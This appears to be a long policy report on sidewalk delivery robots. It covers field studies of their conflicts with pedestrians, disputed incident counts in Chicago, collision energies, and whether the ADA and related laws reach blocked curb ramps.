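The most detailed count comes from Northern Arizona University, where Starship's robots had been delivering food since 2019. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) filmed ten busy spots on the campus over five days in the autumn of 2021. They reviewed 187 hours of the video for moments when a robot and a person crossed the same patch of ground within five seconds of each other. Traffic researchers call the time between the first one leaving and the second one arriving the post-encroachment time. The team classed a time of 1.5 seconds or less as a dangerous conflict and up to 3 seconds as a moderate one.

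They found 192 such interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, including 40 dangerous conflicts and 66 moderate ones. In 12 of the dangerous conflicts, all with pedestrians, the gap was zero, meaning either that the robot and the person collided or that the person was directly above the robot, perhaps stepping over it. The researchers did not separate these two cases, so there could have been anywhere from 0 to 12 collisions.

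"Dangerous" is a strong word for some of these conflicts. The thresholds, which Gehrke and colleagues acknowledge are somewhat arbitrary, come from earlier research on cars turning across cyclists in Montreal. A car turning at 15 miles per hour covers 33 feet in 1.5 seconds, but a Starship robot at 4 miles per hour covers about 9. So if a student crossed a robot's path nine feet behind it, that would count as a dangerous conflict.

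The findings have also changed slightly as others have reported them. In Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, MacGregor and Young (2025) report 60 moderate conflicts and say the robots were mostly to blame. The robot reached the shared spot first in 57 percent of interactions, but that doesn't show who was at fault, because a robot also gets there first when a pedestrian chooses to pass close behind it.

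The team also counted passing robots and pedestrians, which allows a rough estimate of how often dangerous conflicts happen. If each camera contributed about the same amount of video, the averages for the ten sites imply about 3,000 robot passes and 76,000 pedestrian passes. That works out to about one dangerous conflict with a pedestrian for every 80 robot passes, or one for every 2,000 pedestrian passes.

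Pedestrians swerved to avoid robots in 105 of their 169 interactions, and nobody backed up. Someone in a wheelchair can't always swerve. The paths were between about 7 and 21 feet wide, so the study could not show what happens on a four-foot sidewalk. It also counted only people whose paths crossed a robot's, so it would have missed a wheelchair user who saw a robot blocking the way ahead and turned back.

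In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) observed robots on public sidewalks during a city pilot in Pittsburgh in the second half of 2021. They saw no collisions or near-collisions in 25 hours of robot operation, but the conditions were easy. The startup Kiwibot's robots weighed only 34 pounds, and no more than three ran at once. Many routes followed wide or quiet sidewalks, and the company kept the robots in during heavy rain and snow. Residents placed nine orders, so Kiwibot simulated another 1,400.

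Seeing no near-collisions in 25 hours is weak evidence that they don't happen. If they occur at random, then at 95 percent confidence this result rules out only rates higher than about one every eight hours. The pilot's incident records did include a collision with a seated café patron and another with a vehicle, but most of the 17 recorded incidents involved people kicking, flipping or vandalizing the robots.

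The observers also saw robots obstruct the sidewalk indirectly. When one stopped for a mother and four children, the family gathered around it and blocked the way for about a minute. A woman whose two dogs barked at a robot stepped into the street to keep them away from it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. An operator reviewing the robot's record of either event would probably see nothing wrong.

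For *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues searched TikTok in November 2022 for videos of delivery robots having trouble, adding the words "lost" and "why" to their search. In the 117 videos they analyzed, people changed course to make way for a robot 20 times and stopped for one 8 times. In 14 cases a robot could not continue by itself, and passers-by helped in 13 of them.

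These numbers can't show how often incidents happen, because the search terms favored odd behavior and people rarely post videos of robots passing without incident. The videos are more useful for finding kinds of failure that a short field study would miss, such as one robot driving past police tape into a crime scene and another joining a marching band.

The three studies describe only two people with a visible mobility disability meeting a robot. Gehrke and colleagues sorted people into pedestrians, cyclists and others, and did not count wheelchair or cane users. Weinberg and colleagues interviewed one wheelchair user, who met a robot in a crosswalk. She rated it 5 out of 5 for safety because it would stop and wait until she had moved. Yu and colleagues describe an elderly woman on a mobility scooter who had to stop and find a way around a robot, while a man nearby stepped off the sidewalk.

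### Chicago's two records

In Chicago, the companies and the residents have kept separate records of incidents, and the two differ widely. Coco and Serve reported a handful of safety incidents there in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel, according to *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune story reprinted by Government Technology. Axios reported that the form on Josh Robertson's petition had gathered more than 350 incident reports by December 8, 2025. By February 17, 2026, more than 900 people had used the form's incident field, according to the petition's page, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (2025).

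If "a handful" means five, the companies' record works out to one incident every 6,000 miles. Over the same mileage, the petition's December figure works out to one every 86 miles, about 70 times as often, though neither figure is a real rate.

The city's records and the petition's form count different things, so they could differ this much even if both were compiled honestly. Companies must report injuries, and the city's records also list a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that had been flipped over, but the city has not mentioned any requirement to report blocked ramps. Obstruction was the most common complaint on the petition's form, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, and Robertson said that people using wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among those affected.

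Accounts of the same incident can conflict. A Lincoln Park man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him.

People who fill in a form on a petition against the robots probably dislike them more than most residents do, and some used the incident field only to say they were worried about surveillance. But many people whom a robot has blocked will never have heard of the petition, so the count could be too high or too low.

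Publicity probably affects the total as well. The total rose by roughly 550 in the ten weeks to mid-February, during which the campaign made the front page of the Tribune. It had passed 1,000 by early May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026), so it seems to have risen much more slowly after February. Snow may explain part of the winter surge, because it narrows sidewalks and traps robots.

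The biggest gap in the data is the number of encounters, which nobody knows. If the robots met ten people per mile, they would have had 300,000 encounters over 30,000 miles, and the December reports would amount to about one report per 860 encounters. At 100 people per mile, the rate would be about one per 8,600.

Chicago started a third record in December 2025, when it added a category for the robots to its 311 line, as GRASP Lab notes. Neither the companies nor the petitioners control those complaints, but people still have to know about the line and choose to use it.

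### Incidents that never reach a record

Reporting a robot can be difficult. In April 2026, an Avride robot working for Uber Eats bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia street corner, then came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch, but she told The Philadelphia Inquirer that reporting the incident took about ten phone calls and half a day. Uber's support staff did not seem to know that the robots were in the city. A state consumer office sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which does not regulate them, and a 311 dispatcher suggested a police report. The right agency was PennDOT, the state transportation department, which takes complaints about the robots by email.

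Avride officially reported the Philadelphia bump to PennDOT because companies must report incidents within 24 hours. PennDOT said it was the first such incident officially reported in Pennsylvania, which legalized the robots in 2020. But the Pittsburgh pilot recorded a robot colliding with a café patron in 2021, so either nobody passed that collision on to the state or the state did not count it. Avride told the newspaper it has no public data on incidents or complaints in the cities where it operates.

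No federal agency seems to fill the gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested that the newspaper try the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which replied that a sidewalk robot is not a motor vehicle under its statute and referred the matter back to state and local authorities. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center lists inconsistent incident reporting among the main gaps in how governments handle the robots.

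People who were only blocked by a robot have even less reason to spend half a day on the phone to report it. If one blocked person in 50 complains, 20 complaints represent 1,000 blockages, but if one in two complains, they represent 40. Nobody has measured what share of blocked people complain. It could well be lowest among those who meet blocked sidewalks every day and have given up reporting them.

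### How hard a robot can hit

The known injuries range from scratches to broken bones. One of the worst happened in Jersey City in October 2025, when an Uber Eats robot and a cyclist collided in an on-street bike lane. The New Jersey center reports that the cyclist had a concussion and a broken collarbone, and that the robot appeared to be leaving the scene when a bystander stopped it.

The damage a robot could do depends partly on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. At the Los Angeles limits of 100 pounds and 5 miles per hour, a robot has about 113 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 45.4 kg × (2.235 m/s)²). At Pennsylvania's limits of 550 pounds and 12 miles per hour, it has about 3,590 joules, or 32 times as much. Pennsylvania's weight limit is 5.5 times as high, which multiplies the energy by 5.5. Its speed limit is 2.4 times as high, which multiplies the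 energy by about 5.8.

A person does not absorb all of that energy, so it also helps to know how fast the collision would set them moving. If a robot of mass M hits a person of mass m who is standing still, and the two move off together without braking, the person's new speed is the robot's speed multiplied by M/(M + m). The table applies this formula to a 154-pound adult and a 33-pound child.

| Robot | Weight and speed | Energy | Adult's speed after impact | Child's speed after impact |
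|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles limits | 100 lb, 5 mph | 113 joules | 2.0 mph | 3.8 mph |
| Washington State limits | 120 lb, 6 mph | 196 joules | 2.6 mph | 4.7 mph |
| Robot in crash tests | 132 lb, 6.8 mph | 280 joules | 3.2 mph | 5.5 mph |
| District of Columbia limits | 90 lb, 10 mph | 408 joules | 3.7 mph | 7.3 mph |
| Pennsylvania limits | 550 lb, 12 mph | 3,590 joules | 9.4 mph | 11.3 mph |

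The weights are for empty robots in all the statewide and District limits, so a full load would raise the figures.

The crash-test row comes from MacGregor and Young, who report that 60-kilogram robots travelling at 11 kilometers per hour can cause severe injuries. Children are at greater risk because a robot is more likely to hit them directly in the head or torso. A robot of that weight and speed has 280 joules of kinetic energy, which is a useful point of comparison, although the tests do not show that lower energies are safe. Pennsylvania allows nearly 13 times the tested energy. The District of Columbia also allows more than 280 joules, despite having the lowest weight limit in the table, because its speed limit is high.

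Most robots now on sidewalks are well below Pennsylvania's limits. MacGregor and Young put the usual maximum at 45 kilograms and 7 kilometers per hour, or about 85 joules of kinetic energy. Avride told the Inquirer that its robots weigh about 150 pounds, but the New Jersey center gives a maximum of 55 pounds for those in Jersey City. At 5 miles per hour, a robot would carry 170 joules at the heavier weight and 62 at the lighter one. The two sources may be describing different models, but a city that wants to judge the risk should weigh the robots itself.

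With a light robot, a fall is probably more dangerous than the impact. When a 154-pound adult falls and their center of mass drops 80 centimeters, the fall releases about 550 joules, nearly five times the energy of a robot at the Los Angeles limits. A robot can cause a fall without moving. Anthony Jonas, who may be the man from Lincoln Park, told CBS News that he turned a corner in Chicago, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag.

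A cyclist and bicycle weighing 80 kilograms together have about 1,150 joules of kinetic energy at 12 miles per hour, so even a very light robot in their path can cause a serious crash. A weight limit therefore protects pedestrians from a hard impact much better than it protects people who trip over a robot or ride into one.

### Harm without an impact

When a robot blocks a curb ramp, the main danger to someone stuck in the street is a passing car, so the robot's energy doesn't indicate how badly that person could be hurt. A two-ton car at 25 miles per hour carries about 113,000 joules, a thousand times as much as a 100-pound robot at 5 miles per hour. If a car hit someone whom a robot had kept in the road, the crash might be recorded as a car accident, with no mention of the robot.

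Most blockages end with a wait, a detour or a missed bus. Averages can hide this kind of harm. If 999 people lose one second each stepping around a robot and one wheelchair user loses 15 minutes, the average delay is under two seconds. A useful count would list the longest delays separately, along with how far people had to backtrack and any time they spent in the road.

### Data that could settle the dispute

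The operators' cameras already record much of what the two sides disagree about. A city could define a blockage as any time a robot stands on a curb ramp, or leaves less than 36 inches of clear width, while someone is trying to get past. Independent reviewers could watch a random sample of footage, including hours that produced no complaints, with extra hours from ramps and narrow sidewalks. People should classify the footage, because software that mistakes a cane user for an ordinary pedestrian would miscount cane users. Comparing the sample with 311 complaints from the same hours would show what share of blockages people report.

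Showing with 95 percent confidence that robots block fewer than one person in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a blockage. If one encounter in 200 involves someone using a mobility aid, reviewers would need about 600,000 encounters to find 3,000 that involve mobility aids. The Arizona cameras caught about one interaction an hour, so one camera there would take more than 60 years to record that many. A fleet of several hundred robots could collect the footage far sooner, but a city would probably have to make access to the footage a condition of the permit.

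Paying disabled residents to travel the robots' usual routes would be quicker, because every encounter would then involve someone the robots might block. Three hundred encounters without a blockage would put the rate below about one in 100. The residents could also report things that a robot's camera can't capture, such as having stopped using a particular street.

Serious injuries are rarer, so measuring them would require data from many cities, using the same definition of an injury and including the number of miles each fleet travelled. For blockages, the reviewers should also count the parked cars, e-scooters and trash cans in the way on the same blocks before and after the robots arrive, to show how much the robots add to existing obstacles.

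## Whether accessibility law already forbids a blocked sidewalk

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), passed in 1990, contains no rule about delivery robots. Title II applies to state and local governments, and Title III applies to businesses open to the public. A disabled pedestrian has a reasonable claim against the city if robots often block a public sidewalk and the city does little about it. The claim against the robot's operator is much weaker, even though the operator is the one that can move the robot.

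As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have brought or settled an ADA suit over a delivery robot. The known lawsuits rest on other laws. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, sued Starship for negligence and product liability after a robot allegedly backed into her and knocked her down, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue over a collision. The Chicago class actions that CBS News reported concern biometric privacy. Cases about other things left on sidewalks are therefore the best guide to how the ADA applies to robots.

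### Why a sidewalk counts as a city service

Title II forbids a public body to exclude disabled people from its "services, programs, or activities." In *Barden v. City of Sacramento* (2002), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this covers sidewalks, reversing a trial court that had sided with the city. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Title II covers any normal function of a government, and that maintaining sidewalks is plainly one. It added that the federal rule requiring curb ramps would be meaningless if people could not use the sidewalks between them.

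Sacramento had already agreed to deal with its curb ramps. The remaining dispute was about benches, sign posts and wires, which makes *Barden* more relevant to robots than a case about cracked pavement. The city could still argue at trial that removing the barriers would be too great a burden. That defense would be harder to make for robots, because asking a company to move them would cost a city little.

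The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached a similar result on narrower grounds in *Frame v. City of Arlington* (2011). Five people who use motorized wheelchairs had sued Arlington, Texas, over sidewalks they found dangerous or impossible to use. The full court held that building or altering a sidewalk is a public service and that individuals can sue when a city does it badly. The time limit for suing starts when people know, or should know, that they cannot use the sidewalk.

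The ruling in *Frame* covers sidewalks built or altered after January 26, 1992, when Title II took effect. A robot does not alter the sidewalk, so a wheelchair user in Austin or Dallas, where Avride's robots operate, would have to persuade a court to extend *Frame* to what a city allows on its sidewalks, not just how it builds them.

### The duty to keep a ramp usable

The Department of Justice's regulation *§ 35.133 Maintenance of accessible features* (2010) requires a public body to keep the features that disabled people need "in operable working condition" after construction. It makes an exception for "isolated or temporary interruptions in service or access due to maintenance or repairs."

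Read literally, the exception for maintenance or repairs does not cover a robot waiting on a ramp for a gap in traffic. But the Department of Justice has explained the exception more broadly. Under its *28 CFR Part 35, Appendix B* (1991), temporary obstructions are not violations unless a city lets one persist "beyond a reasonable period of time." The department did not specify how many minutes that is, and it declined requests to add specific rules on inspection and staff training.

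When someone later asked the Department of Justice to add the restocking of shelves to the exception, it replied in *Section 35.133 Maintenance of accessible features* (2010) that the rule already allowed this. The reply helps robot companies because restocking is an everyday commercial activity. In practice, though, restocking differs from a robot blocking a sidewalk, because a shop worker can usually pull a cart aside when a customer in a wheelchair asks, and the customer is not waiting in traffic.

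The closest case on a blocked ramp comes from Culver City, which approved its own robot pilot in August 2026. In May 2011, the city and a private club held a car show on downtown streets. A vendor's display, including a golf cart, tables and a canopy, covered the curb ramp in front of a hotel. William Cohen, an elderly guest with dementia who used a cane, tried to step over the curb beside the display and fell on his face.

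The Ninth Circuit's *William Cohen v. City of Culver City* (2014) concerned a ramp that the city had built and then let a vendor cover. The trial court had ruled for the city without a trial because there was another ramp about 20 yards away. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed. They accepted that a city may sometimes send people on a slightly longer route while it is still upgrading old sidewalks. But Culver City had already built this ramp, and they thought it reasonable to require a city in that situation not to make disabled people look for another route.

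The majority said a jury could find against the city on either of two grounds. The display might have blocked the ramp for longer than a reasonable time, which would break the maintenance rule. Or the city might have discriminated by failing to take simple, cheap precautions, such as checking the vendors' layout, keeping displays a few feet back from the ramps, or putting up a sign pointing to the next ramp. According to the permit, the city would review the layout, but apparently nobody did.

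The judges in *Cohen* sent the case back for a possible trial without deciding whether Culver City had broken the law, or even whether Cohen was legally disabled. Judge Rawlinson, dissenting, argued that the ADA requires ready access to the sidewalk system as a whole, and that a usable ramp within 20 yards provided it. If other courts took that view, a city could defend almost any robot blockage at an intersection that has a second ramp. But a ramp 20 yards away would be little help to someone in the middle of the road when the light changes.

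Chicago is under a different appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, which requires more proof. The Ninth Circuit noted that the Seventh had interpreted a nearly identical transport rule to require more than an isolated act of employee negligence. A plaintiff in Chicago would therefore probably have to show a systemic problem in how the city runs its pilot. The thousand or so reports on the petition's form could help, particularly if the city received them and did nothing, although a judge would want better evidence than an online form.

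Courts may also give the Justice Department's views less weight than they once did. *Barden* and *Cohen* both deferred to the department, but in 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. DREDF (2026) cites both *Chevron* and *Cohen* in a brief filed in May in another Ninth Circuit accessibility case. The maintenance rule is probably safe because Congress told the department to write such regulations. Courts are more likely to disregard the phrase about a "reasonable period of time" because it comes from the department's commentary. A court that ignored the commentary might be stricter with cities, since the regulation's exception covers only maintenance and repairs.

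### Forty seconds on a ramp, once and every week

If a robot stops once on a curb ramp for 40 seconds while a wheelchair user waits in the crosswalk, the city has almost certainly not violated Title II. The blockage is short and temporary. The city did not put the robot there and could not have removed it in time. But the maintenance rule's test is how long an obstruction lasts, which does not account for where the person has to wait. A 40-second delay that would be a nuisance on the sidewalk could be fatal in a four-lane street.

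Longer stops are harder for a city to excuse. The Pittsburgh robot that kept Alisa Grishman waiting through three traffic light cycles probably stood there for several minutes. A broken-down robot might block a ramp for the 30 minutes that Kirkland allows for retrieval. The department's commentary allows for isolated mechanical failures, but its examples are elevators and other equipment that provides access, so it doesn't establish that a city may leave somebody else's broken machine on a ramp. A court would probably ask how quickly the city or the company could reasonably have moved it.

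A court is unlikely to find a denial of access if a fleet blocks the same ramp for 40 seconds every week. Those stops add up to about 35 minutes a year, so the ramp is clear more than 99.99 percent of the time. If they fall at random within a 12-hour day, a wheelchair user who reaches the ramp ten times a week would find a robot on it about once in 15 years.

The result changes if the fleet does this at every ramp on a person's route. Someone who crosses 20 such ramps on each of ten weekly trips would meet a blocked one about 1.4 times a year. To block that person every week, robots would have to stand on each ramp about 38 times a week. A claim based on weekly blockages would therefore require a very busy fleet, or one that stops when and where the plaintiff travels. The second is quite likely, because robots and people crowd the same restaurants at lunch and dinner.

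A court would then have to decide whether to consider the blockages together. In a 2019 scooter case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was willing to do so. It accepted that temporary denials of access do not violate the ADA, but let the case continue because the plaintiff, Dee Ann Evans, alleged that abandoned scooters together caused "a lasting and pervasive denial of access." A robot company would reply that scooters can lie on a sidewalk for hours, while robots make many short stops with long clear intervals between them. Plaintiffs could also cite the Justice Department's commentary, which treats repeated mechanical failures as a violation when they result from poor maintenance.

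*Cohen*'s other theory seems more promising for a wheelchair user because it does not depend on adding up seconds. Title II requires cities to make reasonable changes to their policies when needed to avoid discriminating against disabled people. A wheelchair user could ask the city to ban robots from waiting on ramps and to require companies to mark ramps in their maps, which would cost little. Once people had reported the problem, a city that refused would struggle to show that the changes were unreasonable or would fundamentally alter the robot program.

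A permit does not make the city responsible for everything the company does, because Title II regulations provide that a license holder's own activities do not become subject to Title II just because a city licensed them. But *Cohen* suggests that a city takes a legal risk when it lets a business use the sidewalk without considering disabled people. A city with no robot rules may run the same risk, since the scooter plaintiffs sued cities for failing to regulate. A city that allows robots is probably safest if it sets and enforces conditions on ramps and clear width.

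A city in Pennsylvania or another state with a strong preemption law could argue that it cannot reasonably change a policy that the state controls. But Title II also binds states, so a plaintiff could sue the state agency that authorizes the robots and ask it to add a rule about ramps. A state legislature cannot exempt its agencies or cities from federal law by declaring that robots are pedestrians.

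### How the scooter cases ended

Shared electric scooters reached many American sidewalks in 2018, and riders could leave them almost anywhere. Disabled people soon sued cities and scooter companies. These cases are the closest analogy to robots because private companies were using the public sidewalk for business, and the obstacles kept moving.

The most detailed ruling is *Montoya v. City of San Diego* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. Four people with disabilities sued San Diego and several companies, including Bird, Lime, Lyft and Uber. At this stage, the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' factual claims were true and decide only whether the law might give them a remedy.

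The claims against the city survived. San Diego argued that third parties had left the scooters and that state law protected its decisions about policing. The judge replied that the plaintiffs had described more than isolated or temporary barriers, since they alleged that the city had let scooters multiply without rules and had failed to respond to complaints. California's protections for cities could not defeat a federal civil rights claim, but they did limit the money available under state law.

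All the claims against the companies failed. The plaintiffs could have tried to fix most of them, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Montoya v. City of San Diego* records that they filed a new complaint in April 2020 against the city alone. In March 2021, the judge refused to order immediate changes, partly because the plaintiffs had waited about two years to ask and partly because they had shown inconvenience rather than irreparable injury. The judge also twice refused to let them represent all disabled people in the city.

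The parties settled in February 2022. The terms were modest, as the plaintiffs' own lawyers describe them in Disability Rights California's *Montoya et al. v. City of San Diego et al*. San Diego agreed to pay its contractor for more hours of moving and impounding badly parked scooters, adjust the contractor's schedule after hearing from the plaintiffs and others, send hotels flyers about the rules, and improve its website. But the city had already made larger changes after the lawsuit began, including passing new scooter ordinances, creating a way to track complaints, and hiring the contractor.

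Evans's case against Oakland ended similarly. *Oakland, Calif., To Tighten E-Scooter Rules In ADA Suit Deal* (Chiem, 2021) reports that the city agreed to tighten its scooter regulations in a settlement that the court approved in April 2021. Evans, who is legally blind, had accused Oakland of letting companies exploit its walkways for the city's own profit, according to Top Class Actions. In Los Angeles, Uber, Lyft and other defendants at least temporarily escaped another class action in October 2019, according to Law360's *Mia Labowitz v. Bird Rides, Inc. et al*. The judge in the Evans case disagreed with that ruling where the two decisions conflicted. In Minneapolis, the plaintiff in a further suit wanted a court to keep scooters off the sidewalks altogether, according to Smart Cities Dive.

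In San Diego and Oakland, the plaintiffs got better rules without a final judgment on whether scattered, short-lived obstacles violate Title II. People who sue over delivery robots could hope for a similar outcome. It would help them to ask for urgent relief early and to present evidence of people stuck in the road, since inconvenience did not persuade the San Diego judge.

Older sidewalk cases have produced larger changes. In *Curran v. Oakland* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a 25-year plan to repair sidewalks and curb ramps, at an estimated cost of $157 million to $326 million. A broken ramp is much easier to prove and to address in a court order than a robot that leaves after 40 seconds, because the ramp is still broken when an inspector arrives.

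### What the operator owes to people passing by

Title III applies to a business that owns, leases or operates a "place of public accommodation," such as a restaurant, shop, hotel or theater. A robot operator doesn't easily fit that description. In the Ninth Circuit, a place of public accommodation must be a physical place, and an operator's depot is usually closed to the public. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, has held that a business can be covered without a physical place that customers enter, so an operator might fall under Title III there.

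Even if Title III covers an operator, it mainly protects people who want what the business sells. A wheelchair user who cannot reach the food in a robot has been denied part of the delivery service, but someone blocked by the same robot on the way to work has been denied the sidewalk, which belongs to the city. The judge in *Montoya* relied on this distinction, among others, to dismiss the Title III claim, and most of the reasoning would apply to robots.

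| Why the scooter companies won in *Montoya* | Would the reason protect a robot operator? |
|---|---|
| A public sidewalk is not a place of public accommodation | Yes |
| The companies did not own, lease or operate the sidewalk | Probably, though a city permit gives plaintiffs an agreement to cite |
| The plaintiffs lost access to the sidewalk, not to scooter rental | Yes, when the plaintiff is not a customer |
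| The scooters had no link to a physical business | Less clearly, since robots collect food from restaurants |
| Constantly moving scooters are not architectural barriers | Yes |
| Riders left the scooters there, not the companies (state-law claim) | No, because the operator controls the robot |

The strongest Title III claim may be one based on the robots' link to restaurants. The Ninth Circuit has held that Domino's had to make its website and app accessible because they gave customers access to its restaurants. A robot that delivers a restaurant's food is arguably part of that restaurant's service too, though this argument helps customers more than passers-by. If robots waiting for orders regularly blocked the way into a restaurant, a disabled diner could complain of losing access to the restaurant itself. The restaurant would be the natural defendant, provided it had some control over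 where the robots waited.

A private university is a place of public accommodation and controls its own paths. Title III's maintenance rule has the same wording as Title II's, so a student in a wheelchair could hold the university responsible if it let robots block its ramps. Title II applies to a public university, and if the university had a contract with the robot company, the case would resemble *Cohen*. Campuses may therefore be the easiest places to win an ADA claim, even though many of their paths are wider than city sidewalks.

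Platforms such as Uber complicate the legal question because they arrange deliveries without necessarily running the robots. In September 2025, the Justice Department sued Uber under Title III, accusing the company and its drivers of routinely refusing disabled passengers with service dogs or folding wheelchairs. The complaint, *United States of America v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2025), treats Uber as a private transportation company even though drivers use their own cars. The department says it is seeking $125 million for people who had already complained.

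Uber argued that Title III of the ADA does not cover it. In *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, the Department of Justice answered in February 2026 that it does. A federal court in Washington, D.C., had already found it plausible that Title III covers Uber in *ERC v. Uber* (2021), a case brought by a civil rights group. These cases suggest that a platform is not exempt from the ADA just because somebody else owns the vehicle.

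However, they offer little help to someone blocked by an Uber Eats robot. The part of Title III that the department relies on covers companies whose main business is transporting people, but a delivery robot carries food. The people in the complaint were also trying to use Uber's service, unlike a passerby blocked by a robot. The case is more useful as an example of how to prove a pattern. The department could find victims because they had complained to Uber or to the government, whereas people blocked by robots often have nowhere obvious to complain.

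The ADA also forbids anyone, including a company that is not a public accommodation, from interfering with a person's exercise of ADA rights. A plaintiff could argue that a robot on a ramp interferes with the right to use the city's sidewalk. Courts have generally applied this provision to threats, retaliation and similar conduct, so an accidental blockage would probably not be enough. The argument would be somewhat stronger against a company that knew its robots regularly waited on a certain ramp and did not change their map.

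### The federal sidewalk guidelines

The Access Board's guidelines for public rights-of-way set a 48-inch clear width that courts could apply to a blocked sidewalk, but the guidelines bind only where an enforcing agency adopts them. The Department of Justice's *28 CFR Part 35* (2010) explains that the department must issue the enforceable standards and keep them consistent with the Board's minimum guidelines.

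The Board published its final sidewalk guidelines in August 2023. In 2024, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, adopted them for federal property, and the Department of Transportation adopted them for transit stops. The Justice Department, whose standards would apply to city sidewalks generally, does not appear to have adopted them as of late 2026. A robot that leaves 40 inches of clear width on an ordinary city sidewalk therefore breaks no binding federal sidewalk standard, although a city can adopt the guidelines' 48-inch minimum in its own rules.

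Adopting the guidelines would help plaintiffs in robot cases only indirectly, because the guidelines mainly govern how cities build and alter sidewalks, not the robots that use them. But a court applying the maintenance rule would then know how much width the city had to maintain, and could compare it with the space left beside a robot. Until adoption, plaintiffs can rely on Title II's general ban on discrimination. *Barden* and *Cohen* both confirm that a city can violate that ban without breaking a specific sidewalk regulation.

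### State disability laws and white-cane laws

The federal Title III regulations (eCFR) leave in force any state or local law that protects disabled people as strongly as the ADA does, or more strongly. Some of those laws cover private companies that Title II does not.

California's Disabled Persons Act gives disabled people a right to the "full and free use" of sidewalks. The Ninth Circuit revived Cohen's claim under this law against the private club that had organized the car show, in an unpublished companion to its main ruling, *Cohen v. City of Culver City* (2014). The judges reasoned that people can lose equal access to a place without being kept out of it entirely. Cohen's claim under another California civil rights law failed because he had no evidence that the club meant to discriminate.

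The claim against the club is one of the few signs that a private business could be liable to a passer-by for a blocked ramp, but it is a weak one because the ruling is not binding precedent and one judge dissented. The judge in *Montoya* later rejected the same kind of claim against scooter companies, partly because riders had left the scooters on the sidewalk. He distinguished an earlier case in which the owner of a guard dog had failed to prevent foreseeable aggression. A robot operator is more like the dog owner than the scooter companies, because it controls the robot and can foresee what it will do.

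A California plaintiff would still face the other reason for the *Montoya* ruling, which is that the Disabled Persons Act sets no detailed standards of its own. The plaintiff would have to prove an ADA violation or identify a California accessibility standard that the company broke. The building rules cited in *Montoya* covered the surface, width and slope of sidewalks. The judge could not see how they applied to a scooter lying on a sidewalk, and a robot raises the same difficulty. A state legislature could fix this with one sentence making it a violation to leave a robot on a curb ramp while someone needs the ramp.

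Every state has some version of a white-cane law, which typically requires drivers to yield or stop for a blind pedestrian who carries a white cane or uses a guide dog. In California, a driver of an approaching vehicle who fails to yield commits a misdemeanor. Such a law would cover a delivery robot only if the state counts the robot as a vehicle and the remote operator as its driver. In Arizona, a lawfully operated robot is not a vehicle, so a blind pedestrian would have to rely on the duty to yield in the state's robot statute.

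Many white-cane laws also apply only at crossings, and they don't protect a wheelchair user who has no cane or guide dog. They are most useful in a state whose robot law doesn't require robots to yield to people. Even there, a prosecutor would have to decide who was driving when the software was in control.

### Britain and Ontario

British law has a gap much like the one in Title III. The Equality Act 2010 requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people who want to use their services. That duty would cover a robot's customers but probably not people the robot blocks. Councils have broader duties not to discriminate when carrying out public functions and to consider disabled people's needs when making decisions. A council that agreed to a robot service without considering wheelchair users would be open to a legal challenge. It could comply, however, by studying the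 problem, and still allow the robots.

Britain's sidewalk laws are stricter on paper. The Highway Act 1835 forbids driving carriages on sidewalks in England and Wales, and it may well cover delivery robots. A later law makes it an offense to wilfully obstruct a highway without a lawful excuse. Robots operate anyway, and a photograph published by FOX 10 Phoenix shows Starship's robots delivering for Uber Eats in Sheffield in March 2026. A general ban that nobody enforces helps a blocked pedestrian less than a narrower rule that an official is responsible for enforcing.

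Ontario's accessibility law, the AODA, sets standards that include a clear width of 1.5 meters, about 59 inches, for new and rebuilt sidewalks. As in the United States, this mainly governs construction. The province enforces the law, and individuals can't sue under it. A person blocked by a robot could instead file a discrimination complaint with the province's human rights tribunal. A complaint against the city would be simpler than one against the company, because the city provides the sidewalk. Existing law offers no quick remedy for a moving obstacle, so the AODA Alliance's decision to campaign for a specific ban makes sense.

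### A ruling that would settle the question

The most useful case would involve a wheelchair user whom robots had repeatedly blocked on an ordinary route, in a city that had authorized the fleet and received complaints. The robots' logs could show when they stood on each ramp and for how long. An appeals court would have to decide whether many short blockages can add up to a Title II violation, and whether a city must require operators to keep their robots off ramps.

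If the court answered yes to both questions, cities in its region would have to add conditions about ramps or risk losing similar suits. The ruling would not necessarily require a ban, because Title II calls for reasonable changes and a city might show that its conditions work. If the court held that a stop counts only when it is unreasonably long on its own, Title II would do very little about working robots. Disabled pedestrians would then depend on permit conditions and state law, which would make the case for a specific rule on ramps much stronger.

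A court would have to rule separately on whether the operator has a duty under Title III to someone who isn't trying to use its business. The statute focuses on customers, so a broad ruling for passers-by is unlikely, and Congress or a state legislature could create that duty more easily than a court could. The Justice Department could also clarify a city's duties without waiting for a lawsuit, by issuing a regulation that states how the department's maintenance rule applies to moving obstacles and how long one may block a curb ramp.

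## Who pays when a robot blocks or hurts someone

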